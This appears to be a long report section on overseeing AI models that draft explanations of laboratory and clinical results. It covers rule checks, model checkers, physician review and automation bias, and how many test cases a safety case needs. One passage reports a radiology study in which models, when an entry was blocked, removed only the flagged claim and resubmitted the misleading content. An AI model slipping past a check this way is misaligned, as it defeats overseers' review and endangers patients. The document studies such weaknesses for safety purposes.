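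The closest measured test of such checks comes from radiology. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), six models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, wrote entries in simulated patient records. The study used 48 invented cases, 43 of which also had a version with a plausible but misleading statement in an outside document. Eleven fixed rules checked each entry before the software saved it. In a third condition, a smaller model also checked the entries that passed the rules.

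| Safeguard | Attempts with a high-severity error |
|---|---|
| Basic system checks only | 19.4% |
| Fixed rules added | 16.7% |
| Fixed rules and a model checker added | 13.2% |

The improvement from the rules alone is small enough to be due to chance, but both layers together removed about a third of the errors. The rules could check that a cited document existed, was current and belonged to the right patient, but not whether its content was true. In one case, a letter from another hospital gave the wrong side for a collapsed lung. When models made serious errors in the versions with misleading documents, 58% of their wrong statements cited the misleading document, so the cited source did exist.

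When Eminovic and colleagues replaced the small checker with a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 5.5, for two of the six models, the error rate didn't fall. They conclude that the remaining errors looked well supported, so the checker's ability was probably not the main limit.

Around two-thirds of the blocks were unnecessary. With rules alone, half of the unnecessary blocks came from one rule, which rejected any claim about a patient's status that the researchers hadn't defined a check for. A laboratory that holds every sentence its rules don't cover would probably have the same problem.

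The software returned blocked entries to the model for revision, but 41 of the 170 attempts with at least one justified block still ended with a serious error. Sometimes the model deleted only the claim that had triggered the block and resubmitted the misleading content. A held explanation of a laboratory result should therefore go to a person, at least when the error could be dangerous.

The cases were deliberately difficult and the models were writing radiology records, so these percentages don't predict how often a laboratory explanation would be wrong. But they suggest that fixed rules remove fewer errors than one might hope when the source material is misleading.

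### What 1,000 drafts would look like

Suppose a model drafts 1,000 explanations and 40 of them contain an error. The checks hold 32 of these, along with 250 sound drafts.

| | With an error | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held for a person | 32 | 250 | 282 |
| Released | 8 | 710 | 718 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Of the 718 patients who receive an explanation without human review, eight (1.1%) receive a wrong one. Without the checks, 40 of 1,000 patients (4%) would. The reviewer reads 282 drafts instead of 1,000, and only 11% of those contain an error, which matches the share of holds that were justified in the Bangkok pilot. If each draft takes two minutes, review time falls from 33 hours to just over nine. These figures assume that the reviewer corrects every error in the held drafts, which may be optimistic.

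The laboratory can make the checks stricter or looser. The other rows in this table are also invented, but they show a typical pattern.

| Setting | Drafts held | Wrong drafts released | Error rate among released drafts | Additional holds per additional error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 40 | 4.0% | |
| Loose | 100 | 20 | 2.2% | 5 |
| Standard | 282 | 8 | 1.1% | 15 |
| Strict | 597 | 3 | 0.7% | 63 |

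The first errors take little review time to catch because they are obvious, such as a miscopied number. Each additional error takes longer. Moving from standard to strict rules would add over ten hours of work to catch five more errors. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous those five errors are.

The checks are good at finding wrong numbers but poor at finding wrong reasoning, so the eight errors that get through, out of the original 40, will mostly be explanations with correct numbers and a wrong conclusion.

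A detection rate of 80% may also be too optimistic. If the checks removed only a third of the errors, as the two layers did in the radiology experiment, about 27 wrong explanations would reach patients instead of eight.

KingMed's validation method shows roughly how far 1.1% is from normal laboratory practice. If a laboratory required 3,000 released drafts in a row without a correction, a system with this error rate would make about 33 errors and have practically no chance of passing. To have a better than even chance, it could make no more than about one error in 5,000 drafts, or 0.02%, which is also the rate at which the Croatian specialists disagreed with automatic releases.

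Better models would reduce errors but not necessarily the reviewer's workload. If a new model made 10 errors in 1,000 drafts and the checks performed as before, only two errors would pass the checks. But the checks would still hold about 266 drafts, and the reviewer would find an error in only one out of 33 of them.

### A model as the verifier

Some researchers propose the reverse, where a language model decides which laboratory results need a person's attention. The main argument is that this would reduce unnecessary holds. A fixed rule holds an unusual result even when the patient's diagnosis explains it, and Limpornpugdee and colleagues couldn't get clinical information into their system. A model could read the diagnosis, the earlier results and the doctor's notes together.

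Models can also proofread better than people. According to Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.8% of the errors planted in simulated discharge summaries, while cancer specialists found an average of 47.8%. Some of the errors were laboratory values that didn't match. But a detection rate doesn't measure how often a model raises false alarms. Errors are rarer in routine work than in a test with planted ones, so false alarms could take up most of the reviewer's time.

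In the preprint *Privacy-Preserving LLM Middleware in LIS*, Zihao Zhou of Chongqing Medical University tested the idea on clotting results. Zhou ran a small version of Qwen2.5 on an ordinary computer, so that no patient data would have to leave the clinic. The model interpreted 2,000 synthetic APTT results with noise added to the text, such as altered wording. It agreed with the guidelines in 97% of cases, compared with 10% for a rule-based program, and took 1.4 seconds per case.

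The comparison with rules is not convincing. According to Zhou's supplementary material, 1,500 of the 2,000 cases were normal, so a program that called every result normal would have classified 75% of them correctly. The rules scored 10%, which suggests that they mostly failed to read the altered text. Autoverification rules normally work on numbers and codes directly from the analyser, and well-designed ones hold anything they can't read, which delays the result but doesn't mislead anyone. The Bangkok laboratory checks for heparin contamination, one of Zhou's three categories, with a single rule that holds an APTT above 90 seconds if the PT is normal.

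The model also made what Zhou calls critical violations in 1.5% of cases. At the Bangkok hospital, which runs about 150,000 clotting tests a year, that rate would mean 2,250 critical violations annually. The expert judge in the study's independent check was an AI system, so the good agreement it reports (kappa 0.88) isn't agreement with a laboratory specialist. The study shows that a small local model can read messy text quickly, but not that it could safely replace rules in a real laboratory.

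A much larger study, Fudan University's *Multi-center Validation Study of a Large Language Model-based Intelligent Agent* (NCT07607184), is to include about 20,000 people who have routine blood counts. In one group, a model will help staff review the counts by combining them with the patient's diagnosis and earlier results, while in the other, staff will review them as usual. Enrolment had not begun when the registration was last updated in May 2026, and completion is planned for August 2027.

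The primary outcome is turnaround time, so the study could succeed even if the model caused staff to miss more cases of leukaemia, as long as reports went out sooner. Fudan University states in its registration that the study poses no risk to participants because nobody has to give extra blood, but the model's advice could lead staff to release a count that they would otherwise have checked under the microscope. The researchers could measure this risk by having specialists review a random sample of released counts from both groups, without knowing which group each came from.

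People can test a rule properly, which is the case for putting rules around the model instead of letting the model judge the results. To check a rule that holds any potassium above 5.1, a laboratory needs to try only a few values on either side of 5.1, and the rule will behave the same way next year. A model has no visible threshold to test. It may judge two almost identical reports differently, and an update can change its behaviour without anyone in the laboratory changing anything. GPT-4's poor performance with samples that contained drip fluid also shows that a model can be worse than trained staff at this kind of task, though GPT-4 is now old.

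A laboratory can combine the two arrangements by letting the model add holds but not remove them. The rules would first hold everything they hold now, and the model would then read the remaining results and pick out those that look wrong given the patient's history. If the model failed completely, the laboratory would be no worse off than with its rules alone, apart from the time spent on false alarms and as long as staff hadn't started to rely on the model. But staff would have more results to review. To save them time, the model would have to release some results that the rules had held, and the laboratory would first need to know how many of those releases would be wrong.

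## Does human review catch the mistakes?

Holding a suspicious draft only helps if the reviewer notices what is wrong. In the invented example of 1,000 explanations, the reviewer corrected all 32 faulty drafts that the checks held, so only the eight that the checks missed reached patients. In the closest real experiment, physicians missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts they read. At that rate, 29 wrong explanations would reach patients instead of eight. A reviewer who knows why the software held a draft would probably do better, but it isn't safe to assume they would catch every mistake.

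### Stanford's drafting tool

Stanford Health Care's tool drafts a plain-language explanation of a patient's test results. A physician reads each draft, edits it if necessary and then sends it, according to *AI tool assists doctors in sharing lab results* (Armitage, 2025). Physicians don't have to use the drafts. Ten primary care physicians tried the tool for a month. Stanford made changes based on their feedback, and 24 then used it for another two months. The feedback was positive but anecdotal.

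*Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations* (Shah, Nair and colleagues, 2025, JAMA Network Open) reports that 93 of the 244 clinicians who had used the tool at least once (38%) answered a follow-up survey in early 2025. The tool used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model.

| Opinion | Share of the 93 who agreed |
|---|---|
| Easy to use | 84.9% |
| Expect to use it long-term | 82.8% |
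| Useful for laboratory results | 72.0% |
| Improves efficiency | 71.0% |
| Useful for imaging results | 63.4% |
| Ready for broad implementation | 53.8% |

Far more clinicians wanted to keep the tool than thought it was ready for everyone, and their written comments help explain why. Of 16 comments about accuracy, 13 were negative, as were 6 of 11 about completeness. One clinician complained of "some labs not addressed or incorrectly addressed". The median estimate of time saved was 1.1 minutes per result, but estimates ranged from 5 minutes saved to 3.3 minutes lost.

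None of this measures missed errors. Every complaint about accuracy came from a clinician who had spotted a mistake, and a clinician who sent a wrong explanation without noticing had no reason to rate the tool lower. To count missed errors, someone would have to check the sent comments against the original results. Research on AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded consultations, has the same gap. *From authoring to editing* points out that this research measures time and workload, but not whether physicians catch errors or even review the drafts.

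Another Stanford study did check drafts, though these were replies to patients' messages. In Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, a physician found at least one error in 57 of 100 drafts, mostly in clinical reasoning. The share among all drafts is probably lower, because the researchers chose many drafts that an automated check had flagged. The study also assessed the drafts rather than the edited replies, so it doesn't show how many errors reached patients.

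### Why correct-looking drafts get less checking

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two forms. In an error of commission, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it, for example by approving a draft that attributes a high potassium to kidney disease even though the creatinine is normal. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them to. If a draft leaves out the laboratory's haemolysis comment, the clinician may forget it.

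Wrong suggestions can make even specialists much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. In a simulation with 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong advice made people less accurate than they were with no advice. A reviewer who starts from a wrong draft may therefore do worse than one who has no draft.

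A model's fluent text probably makes reviewers more likely to miss its mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the idea plausible but found no study that tested it directly. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a related experiment in which model-written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

Time pressure matters because a clinician can approve a draft in seconds but needs longer to check it. To verify that a potassium of 5.9 is accurate, the clinician has to open the laboratory's comments, the earlier results and the medication list. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a machine more often when its output is harder to check.

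A low error rate also weakens checking. Suppose a clinician reviews 20 drafts a day and one in 200 is wrong. A wrong draft will appear about once every ten working days, and on the other days a quick skim works as well as a careful check. A better model can then improve safety less than expected. If the error rate falls from 4% to 1% but the share of errors that clinicians catch falls from two-thirds to one-third, the rate of wrong messages sent falls only by half, from 1.3% to 0.7%.

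Not every study finds that doctors adopt what a model writes. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of physicians who hadn't. That is good evidence against wholesale copying. But these physicians saw the patient, whereas a clinician who approves a result comment may have only the draft and the chart. The comparison would also hardly change if physicians had missed a few of the chatbot's errors.

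### Physicians and four faulty drafts

In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues tested whether 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area would catch errors when reviewing and editing 18 drafted replies to patients' messages. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that four drafts contained serious errors: one misspelt a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed signs of a possible blood clot, and one attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis to a stomach bug.

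PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports on 20 physicians who reviewed four faulty AI-generated drafts. On average, they missed the errors in two-thirds of these drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. At least 13 missed each error, and only five recognised the problem with a child's diagnosis.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unchanged. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft and still left the error in. A hospital therefore can't treat edits as proof that someone checked the content.

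Although the physicians had just missed most of the errors, 90% said afterwards that they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use. These opinions are about as favourable as those in Stanford's survey.

The experiment was small and didn't use laboratory reports. The physicians may have taken less care because no real patient was waiting. But 22% of the drafts had a serious error, which is probably more than clinicians see in practice and should have kept the physicians alert. Every physician worked from drafts, so it's also unclear how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing the reply themselves.

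Still, the result is a better starting point than an optimistic assumption. The earlier estimate that one patient in 5,000 would receive a dangerous mistake assumed that clinicians catch four out of five. If they catch only one out of three, the estimate rises to one in 1,500.

Researchers disagree on whether omissions are harder to catch than false statements. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes missing information as harder to detect than invented information. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) notes that the physicians in Biro's planted-error study caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors. That comparison is based on four drafts, which are too few to settle the question.

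### When fixing a draft takes longer than writing one

A flawed draft costs time even when the clinician catches every mistake. In July 2026, Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) announced the results of a study based on 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinicians. The full paper is Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*

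Seegmiller and colleagues compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written to the same message. A trained model matched the sentences, then counted what the clinician would have to delete and add. The best commercial set-up was Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions about what a good reply contains. Clinicians would keep about 20% of the text in its drafts, and the drafts would contain 43% of what the clinicians wanted to say. The researchers estimate that the best models would reduce editing by 25% to 26% compared with writing the whole reply.

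Much of that editing happens because clinicians differ in what they would tell a patient, not because the draft contains errors. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, it saved only 24%.

Other edits matter for safety. Before adaptation, the smaller models included a medical assessment in 89% of their replies, compared with 34% for clinicians. They asked about symptoms in 2%, compared with 36% for clinicians. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux had written about constant nausea. The draft suggested that her medicine might require a change in diet, but the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. When interpreting a laboratory result, a physician might similarly ask whether the patient takes biotin.

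The study estimated how much clinicians would edit drafts but did not estimate how much time they would save. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, says colleagues save about 25% of their time on short messages but may lose time if they have to change 75% of a draft. He guesses that the benefit would be substantial only if clinicians had to edit less than 30%. Sarah Preum, another co-author, warns that doctors could end up cleaning up after the AI.

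Hospitals have also had mixed results with AI-drafted replies to patients. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that clinicians at a Dutch hospital started from the draft for 58% of 919 messages, but fewer than half of those replies kept more than a tenth of the draft's text. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of drafts, and that staff had more to read because the software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that received no response.

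Even good AI drafts may not save time if clinicians check them properly. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians changed only about 8% of the text in 24 reports but didn't report significant time savings, because they remained responsible and had to verify everything. If a hospital reports large time savings from drafts, it should find out whether they come from reduced typing or from less careful review.

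### Four kinds of oversight

A hospital doesn't have to review everything or nothing.

| Oversight | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every output before release | New systems, and results that could change treatment | Attention fades when most drafts are right |
| Flagged outputs before release | Large numbers of mostly routine results | Nobody reads an error that wasn't flagged |
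| A sample after release | Tracking the error rate of low-risk explanations | The patient has already read the explanation |
| None | General information, such as what creatinine is | Only the patient can notice a mistake |

Usually no one reviews what public chatbots say, even when they interpret a person's own test results. This use goes well beyond the one in the last row of the table.

If people review only flagged outputs, they can't catch mistakes in the outputs that aren't flagged. Fixed rules can flag some outputs and a second model can flag others, but Fox and colleagues found that models used as checkers are poor at noticing omissions. They gave checkers pairs of clinical notes, one sound and one with a single error, and measured how often the checker scored the faulty note lower. Guessing would give a rate of 0.50. Eight checker designs achieved rates of 0.79 to 0.94 when the error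 was added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when something was missing.

Detection improved when the checker first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. Even then, the better of two methods flagged only 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of sound notes. This is easier for laboratories because the report is already a list, so fixed rules can look for each item.

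Review after release is suited to errors that do little harm before they are corrected. If a patient reads that a potassium of 7.1 mmol/L is harmless, a correction the next day could come too late. Reviewers should also oversample abnormal results, because a random sample would be mostly normal reports and contain few dangerous mistakes.

### What the reviewer needs to see

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader adds little if both readers fail on the same cases. Suppose a model makes 40 errors. If the clinician reviewing its output misses one in ten, four errors get through. But if the errors are concentrated in cases that also confuse clinicians, the clinician might miss half, and 20 would get through.

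For laboratory results, different information is one way to make the two readers fail on different cases. A clinician who sees only the model's paragraph can't discover that the model left out the haemolysis comment. The screen should therefore show, next to the draft:

- the original values with their units, reference intervals and flags
- the laboratory's comments and any warnings about the sample
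- earlier results with their dates
- the patient's age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and supplements
- the reason for the hold, if the software held the draft

In the study of 24 reports, physicians said that seeing charts next to the text helped them verify each section. Explanations of the model's reasoning are less useful than the data. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that such explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

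How clinicians make corrections also matters. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. Telling the model what to change took less effort than editing the text themselves, but it introduced errors. A clinician who asks the model to rewrite a draft should therefore check the new version against the test results again.

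A hospital could also test its reviewers, as a laboratory tests its analysers, by occasionally putting a draft with a known error into the queue, blocking it from reaching a patient, and recording whether the clinician corrected it. The safety calculation could then use the measured share of planted errors that reviewers catch instead of a guess. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, such as a wrong reference interval, because obvious misprints would overstate how many real errors reviewers catch.

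### Utah's staged pilot

Oversight can also loosen as experience grows. In autumn 2026, Utah let an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne. It can only choose among preapproved topical treatments, and the pilot excludes severe acne and oral medicines. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out.
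2. The system then issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards every day.
3. Finally, a physician reviews a sample each week.

The second stage ends at the 500th patient, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). ASCO AI in Oncology reports that the stage covers 500 patients, which could mean it ends at the 600th.

These numbers are large enough to reveal a common problem but not a rare one. If a harm affects one patient in 1,000, the chance that at least one of 500 patients suffers it is 39% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰).

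| The harm affects | Chance of at least one case in 100 patients | In 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

Extending the second stage to the 600th patient would raise the 39% to only 45%. The table also assumes that the reviewer recognises every case. If reviewers caught only a third, as in Biro's simulation, the 39% would fall to 15%. Some harms, such as a bad skin reaction, may appear only after the physician has reviewed the prescription.

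The weekly sample can show that the error rate has risen, but it can't protect most of the patients affected. In Utah's earlier pilot of prescription renewals by the company Doctronic, reviewers are eventually supposed to check about 10% of prescriptions, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. At that rate, reviewers would never see about nine in ten harmful prescriptions.

For mild acne, this may be a reasonable tradeoff, because a wrong cream seldom causes serious harm. The same patient numbers would be far too small for a model that explains laboratory results. If one report in 500 contained a critical value, the first 500 patients would include about one, so the pilot could finish its second stage having tested the most dangerous mistake at most once.

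The stages also end after a set number of patients, whereas KingMed's count restarted from zero if its rules let an error through. This matters because reviewers do disagree with some recommendations. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, so its reviewers might disagree with about four of the first 100. In Doctronic's first five months, its own physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Some disagreements are harmless differences of opinion, but a programme needs to decide beforehand how many serious ones would keep it in the first stage.

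Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending that earlier pilot.

### Essential check or convenient scapegoat?

The argument for expert review is that clinicians have relevant knowledge and can gather more. They can ask whether a patient is pregnant, look at the tube's history or telephone someone whose potassium is 7.1. Burdick doesn't foresee a time when a portal could reply to patients without a clinician editing the message first. Review can also remove many errors. *For the record* cites research on speech-recognition notes in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers would probably remove a smaller share of a language model's errors, because a misheard word often looks out of place in a sentence and a wrong interpretation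 of a correct potassium result doesn't.

The opposing argument is that review mainly changes who gets the blame. A company can describe its product as a drafting aid, and a hospital can say that a clinician approved every message. If a patient is then harmed, the clinician's name is on the explanation, even if the model wrote it and the hospital allowed 20 seconds to check it. Whoever regulators and courts hold liable, a clinician who lacks the time or data to find a mistake is a weak safeguard. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) warns that people who rely on a system may also gradually lose the skill to check it.

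Both arguments are partly right. Clinicians catch some errors that no rule or model would, so removing them from decisions about dangerous results would be reckless. But the experiments don't support treating a clinician's signature as proof that an explanation is correct. A hospital that hasn't measured its own reviewers would be prudent to assume that they catch about a third of serious errors, and to use the model only where the remaining risk is acceptable.

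That also affects how a hospital should spend its clinicians' time. Reading 1,000 drafts at 20 seconds each takes about five and a half hours. In the same time, clinicians could give the 100 most worrying reports more than three minutes each, long enough to open the chart and look at earlier results. The other 900 would then need strict automated checks and regular sampling, or a fixed message written by clinicians instead of a model's draft.

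## What testing would justify deployment?

Once a hospital has measured how many errors its reviewers miss, it can work out how reliable the model itself has to be. It then has to show that the model is that reliable, and notice if this changes. It can set all this out in a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

The use has to be narrow enough to test. "Explaining laboratory results" covers thousands of tests and every kind of reader, so nobody could test it all. A more manageable use is drafting comments on the basic metabolic panel, a common American set of eight blood tests: sodium, potassium, chloride, bicarbonate, glucose, calcium, urea nitrogen and creatinine.

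### A safety case for one panel

Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft these comments for its adult outpatients. The hospital keeps the model version, prompt and settings fixed. Software sends the model only complete reports without a critical value, and a clinician reads each draft alongside the report and the chart before the patient sees it. The top claim of the safety case could be that no more than one patient in 10,000 receives a comment that could lead to serious harm.

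That number is invented. A real hospital would have to choose its own before testing, because it's tempting to choose a limit that the results already meet. Five smaller claims support the top one:

| Claim | Evidence | What would withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| The model gets complete, suitable reports | Software tests, audit of live reports | A critical value reaches the model, or a laboratory comment doesn't |
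| The model rarely drafts a dangerous comment | Test set, old records, silent running | Too many dangerous drafts, or a new model version |
| Reviewers catch the share of errors that the calculation assumes | Planted errors | The measured share falls below that figure |
| Patients understand the comments and act on them | Prospective trial | Patients delay care that their results call for |
| Staff would notice if the system got worse | Trial run with a deliberately weakened model | Monitoring misses the weakened model |

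All five claims have to hold, because even a very accurate model can mislead a patient if the software drops the haemolysis comment. The last column is there so that people keep using the safety case after approval.

The second claim also requires the hospital to know which model it is using. Ulutaş and Pekmezci tested public chatbots and could see only the product names, not the exact version or whether the company had changed it. To avoid this, the hospital needs a contract that gives it a fixed version and warning of any change.

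### How many cases are enough?

In Ulutaş and Pekmezci's benchmark, two of ChatGPT-5.2's 100 answers contained clearly unsafe advice. That gives an estimated rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2% to 7.0%. If the true rate were 7%, about one in 40 sets of 100 answers would contain two or fewer unsafe ones. The benchmark therefore can't distinguish a model that gives unsafe advice once in 500 answers from one that gives it once in 14.

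A perfect result leaves room for doubt too. If a model fails with probability p, its chance of getting through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

highest plausible failure rate = 3 ÷ n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in their own patients. It works when there are more than 30 cases.

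| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 22 in a million | About 136,000 |

The rate in the last row is roughly that of postanalytical errors recorded in Lin's laboratory in St. Louis, where they made up 3.7% of 600 errors per million results. Dividing the 972 postanalytical errors by all 37.7 million results gives 26 per million, which would require about 116,000 cases. One failure during the test would raise the last row's requirement from 136,000 cases to about 216,000.

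The two rates aren't strictly comparable. Lin counted errors that staff or computer reports had picked up, whereas specialists testing a model look for errors in every answer. The laboratory's rate is per billable result and includes postanalytical errors of every severity, while a comment covers a whole panel and the top claim concerns only serious harm. A model that met a rate of 22 per million could therefore be safer or less safe than the laboratory. But the calculation still shows that a benchmark of 100 cases is more than a thousand times too small to support such a claim. At two minutes per comment, a specialist would need over 4,500 hours to mark 136,000 of them.

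The hospital needs fewer test cases because its reviewers catch some of the model's errors. If they catch one in three, as physicians did in Biro's simulation, the model can draft a dangerous comment in at most about one in 6,700 panels and still meet the top claim. Showing this takes 20,000 cases without a failure. If reviewers catch nine in ten, the limit rises to one in 1,000 panels, which takes 3,000 cases without a failure to show. Improving the review may therefore cost less than further testing, provided the hospital plants errors to confirm that reviewers catch nine in ten.

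Selecting high-risk cases for the test saves even more work. Perhaps one panel in 50 contains a result for which a wrong comment could do serious harm, such as a potassium of 5.9 mmol/L. A run of 3,000 consecutive panels would include about 60 of these. Even if the model handled all 60 safely, the hospital could only rule out a failure rate above 5% in this group. If it instead collected 3,000 risky panels and the model handled all of them safely, it could rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000. Because risky panels make up a fiftieth of the total, they would then account for at most 20 dangerous comments per million panels. The hospital would still need to test ordinary panels separately, since a model can also harm someone with normal results, for instance by suggesting that they no longer need a medicine.

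A test that allows no failures is hard to pass. A model that drafts a dangerous comment on an average of 1 in 10,000 panels has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without one. For an even chance, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 43,000. A hospital could use a larger test and allow a few failures, but it has to set the number of failures allowed in advance. Otherwise, it could keep testing until the model passed by chance.

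The formula also assumes that the cases resemble real ones and are independent. Ten wordings of the same report are not independent, so they count as closer to one case than ten.

### Building the test set

Nguyen and colleagues show how to produce many test questions with little effort. Their software generated 1,624 questions from real hospital records and presented the same measurements in three formats, so they could measure how much the format alone affected the score. A hospital could do the same with its own old panels, using software to create the variants and calculate the correct values. Specialists would specify what a safe comment must and must not contain.

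| Variation | Example | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Different units | Creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL, then 88 µmol/L | Both drafts reach the same conclusion |
| Missing interval | Chloride of 108 mmol/L with no interval | Draft asks for the interval or says that its range is general |
| Either side of a limit | Potassium of 5.1, then 5.2 mmol/L, with an upper limit of 5.1 | Draft calls only the 5.2 high, and calmly |
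| Impossible result | Sodium of 14 mmol/L | Draft suggests a mistake and offers no diagnosis |
| Critical value | Potassium of 7.1 mmol/L | Software diverts the report, and if the model gets it anyway, the draft advises urgent care |
| Repeated runs | Same report 20 times | All 20 drafts pass |
| Reworded text | "Haemolysed", "slight haemolysis", "haem ++" | Every draft keeps the warning |

The software is supposed to hold some of these reports before they reach the model, but the test should include them anyway because the software could fail.

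A group of variants of the same report should count as correct only if the model gets all of them right. Otherwise, a model that calls every potassium above 5 "high" could get half marks for a pair of results on either side of the report's upper limit without using that limit. Some reports should have a deliberately altered reference interval, to test whether the model uses the interval it is given. The test set also needs plenty of unremarkable panels, because a model that sends everyone to a doctor would otherwise score very well.

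If clinicians can ask the model to revise a draft, the test has to include conversations. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that changing a single question only modestly affected medical answers, but accuracy fell markedly when misleading information arrived over several turns. Claude Sonnet 4 lost the most accuracy of the general-purpose models in that study. The models are now old, but a clinician who types "isn't this just his kidneys?" could still push a newer one towards a wrong comment.

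The cases should also be new to the model. Ulutaş and Pekmezci recommend unpublished cases or ones that postdate the model's training. A hospital regularly produces such cases and can use them for testing if it does not share them with the developer.

### Scoring severity separately

Specialists should score each draft for quality and, separately, for the worst harm it could do if the patient acted on it. Doshi (2026), in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, used a severity scale from 0 to 5, on which "stop your insulin" scores 5 and a suggestion to try a saline rinse scores 1. The most severe category determines the score for the whole answer, whereas an average could hide one fatal sentence among nine harmless ones.

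A hospital that sees only a model's average safety score can't tell how often the model breaks safety requirements. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models on the records of 405 patients with cancer of the upper throat. They wrote 17,688 criteria, about 19 per case, by fitting reusable templates to the facts about each patient. The models' average scores for keeping to safety requirements were between 77.5 and 97.1 out of 100, yet the median model broke at least one requirement in 87.7% of the cases about cancer staging and 16.1% of those about follow-up. Staging was unusually difficult, and a broken requirement doesn't always mean harm.

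For the metabolic panel, the hospital could set a strict limit on dangerous drafts and a looser limit on drafts that would cause an unnecessary appointment. It could then use the average only to compare models that meet both limits.

### Why a good benchmark score can mislead

How a hospital sets up a model can matter more than which model it chooses. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions. A radiologist had labelled every option, so the researchers could distinguish harmless wrong answers from high-risk ones, which could plausibly lead to harm, delay or major mismanagement. They also counted dangerous overconfidence, meaning high-risk wrong answers that a model kept giving when asked the same question again. The table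 shows averages for five of the conditions.

| What the model received | Correct | High-risk error | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Clinician's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Same explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Text from a simple search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |

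Accuracy and safety mostly improved together, so the title overstates the case a little. But the multi-step search produced more correct answers and slightly more high-risk errors than the simple one. One distracting sentence lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points but raised high-risk errors by about a third. A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose the multi-step search and overlook the effect of the distracting sentence.

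The clinician's explanation is a best case, because the clinician knew the answer when writing it. Even so, the experimental condition accounted for 45% of the variation in high-risk errors and the model family for only 8%. A hospital therefore needs to test the whole system, with its own prompt, reference interval table and report format. A company's benchmark of the model alone is weak evidence about that system.

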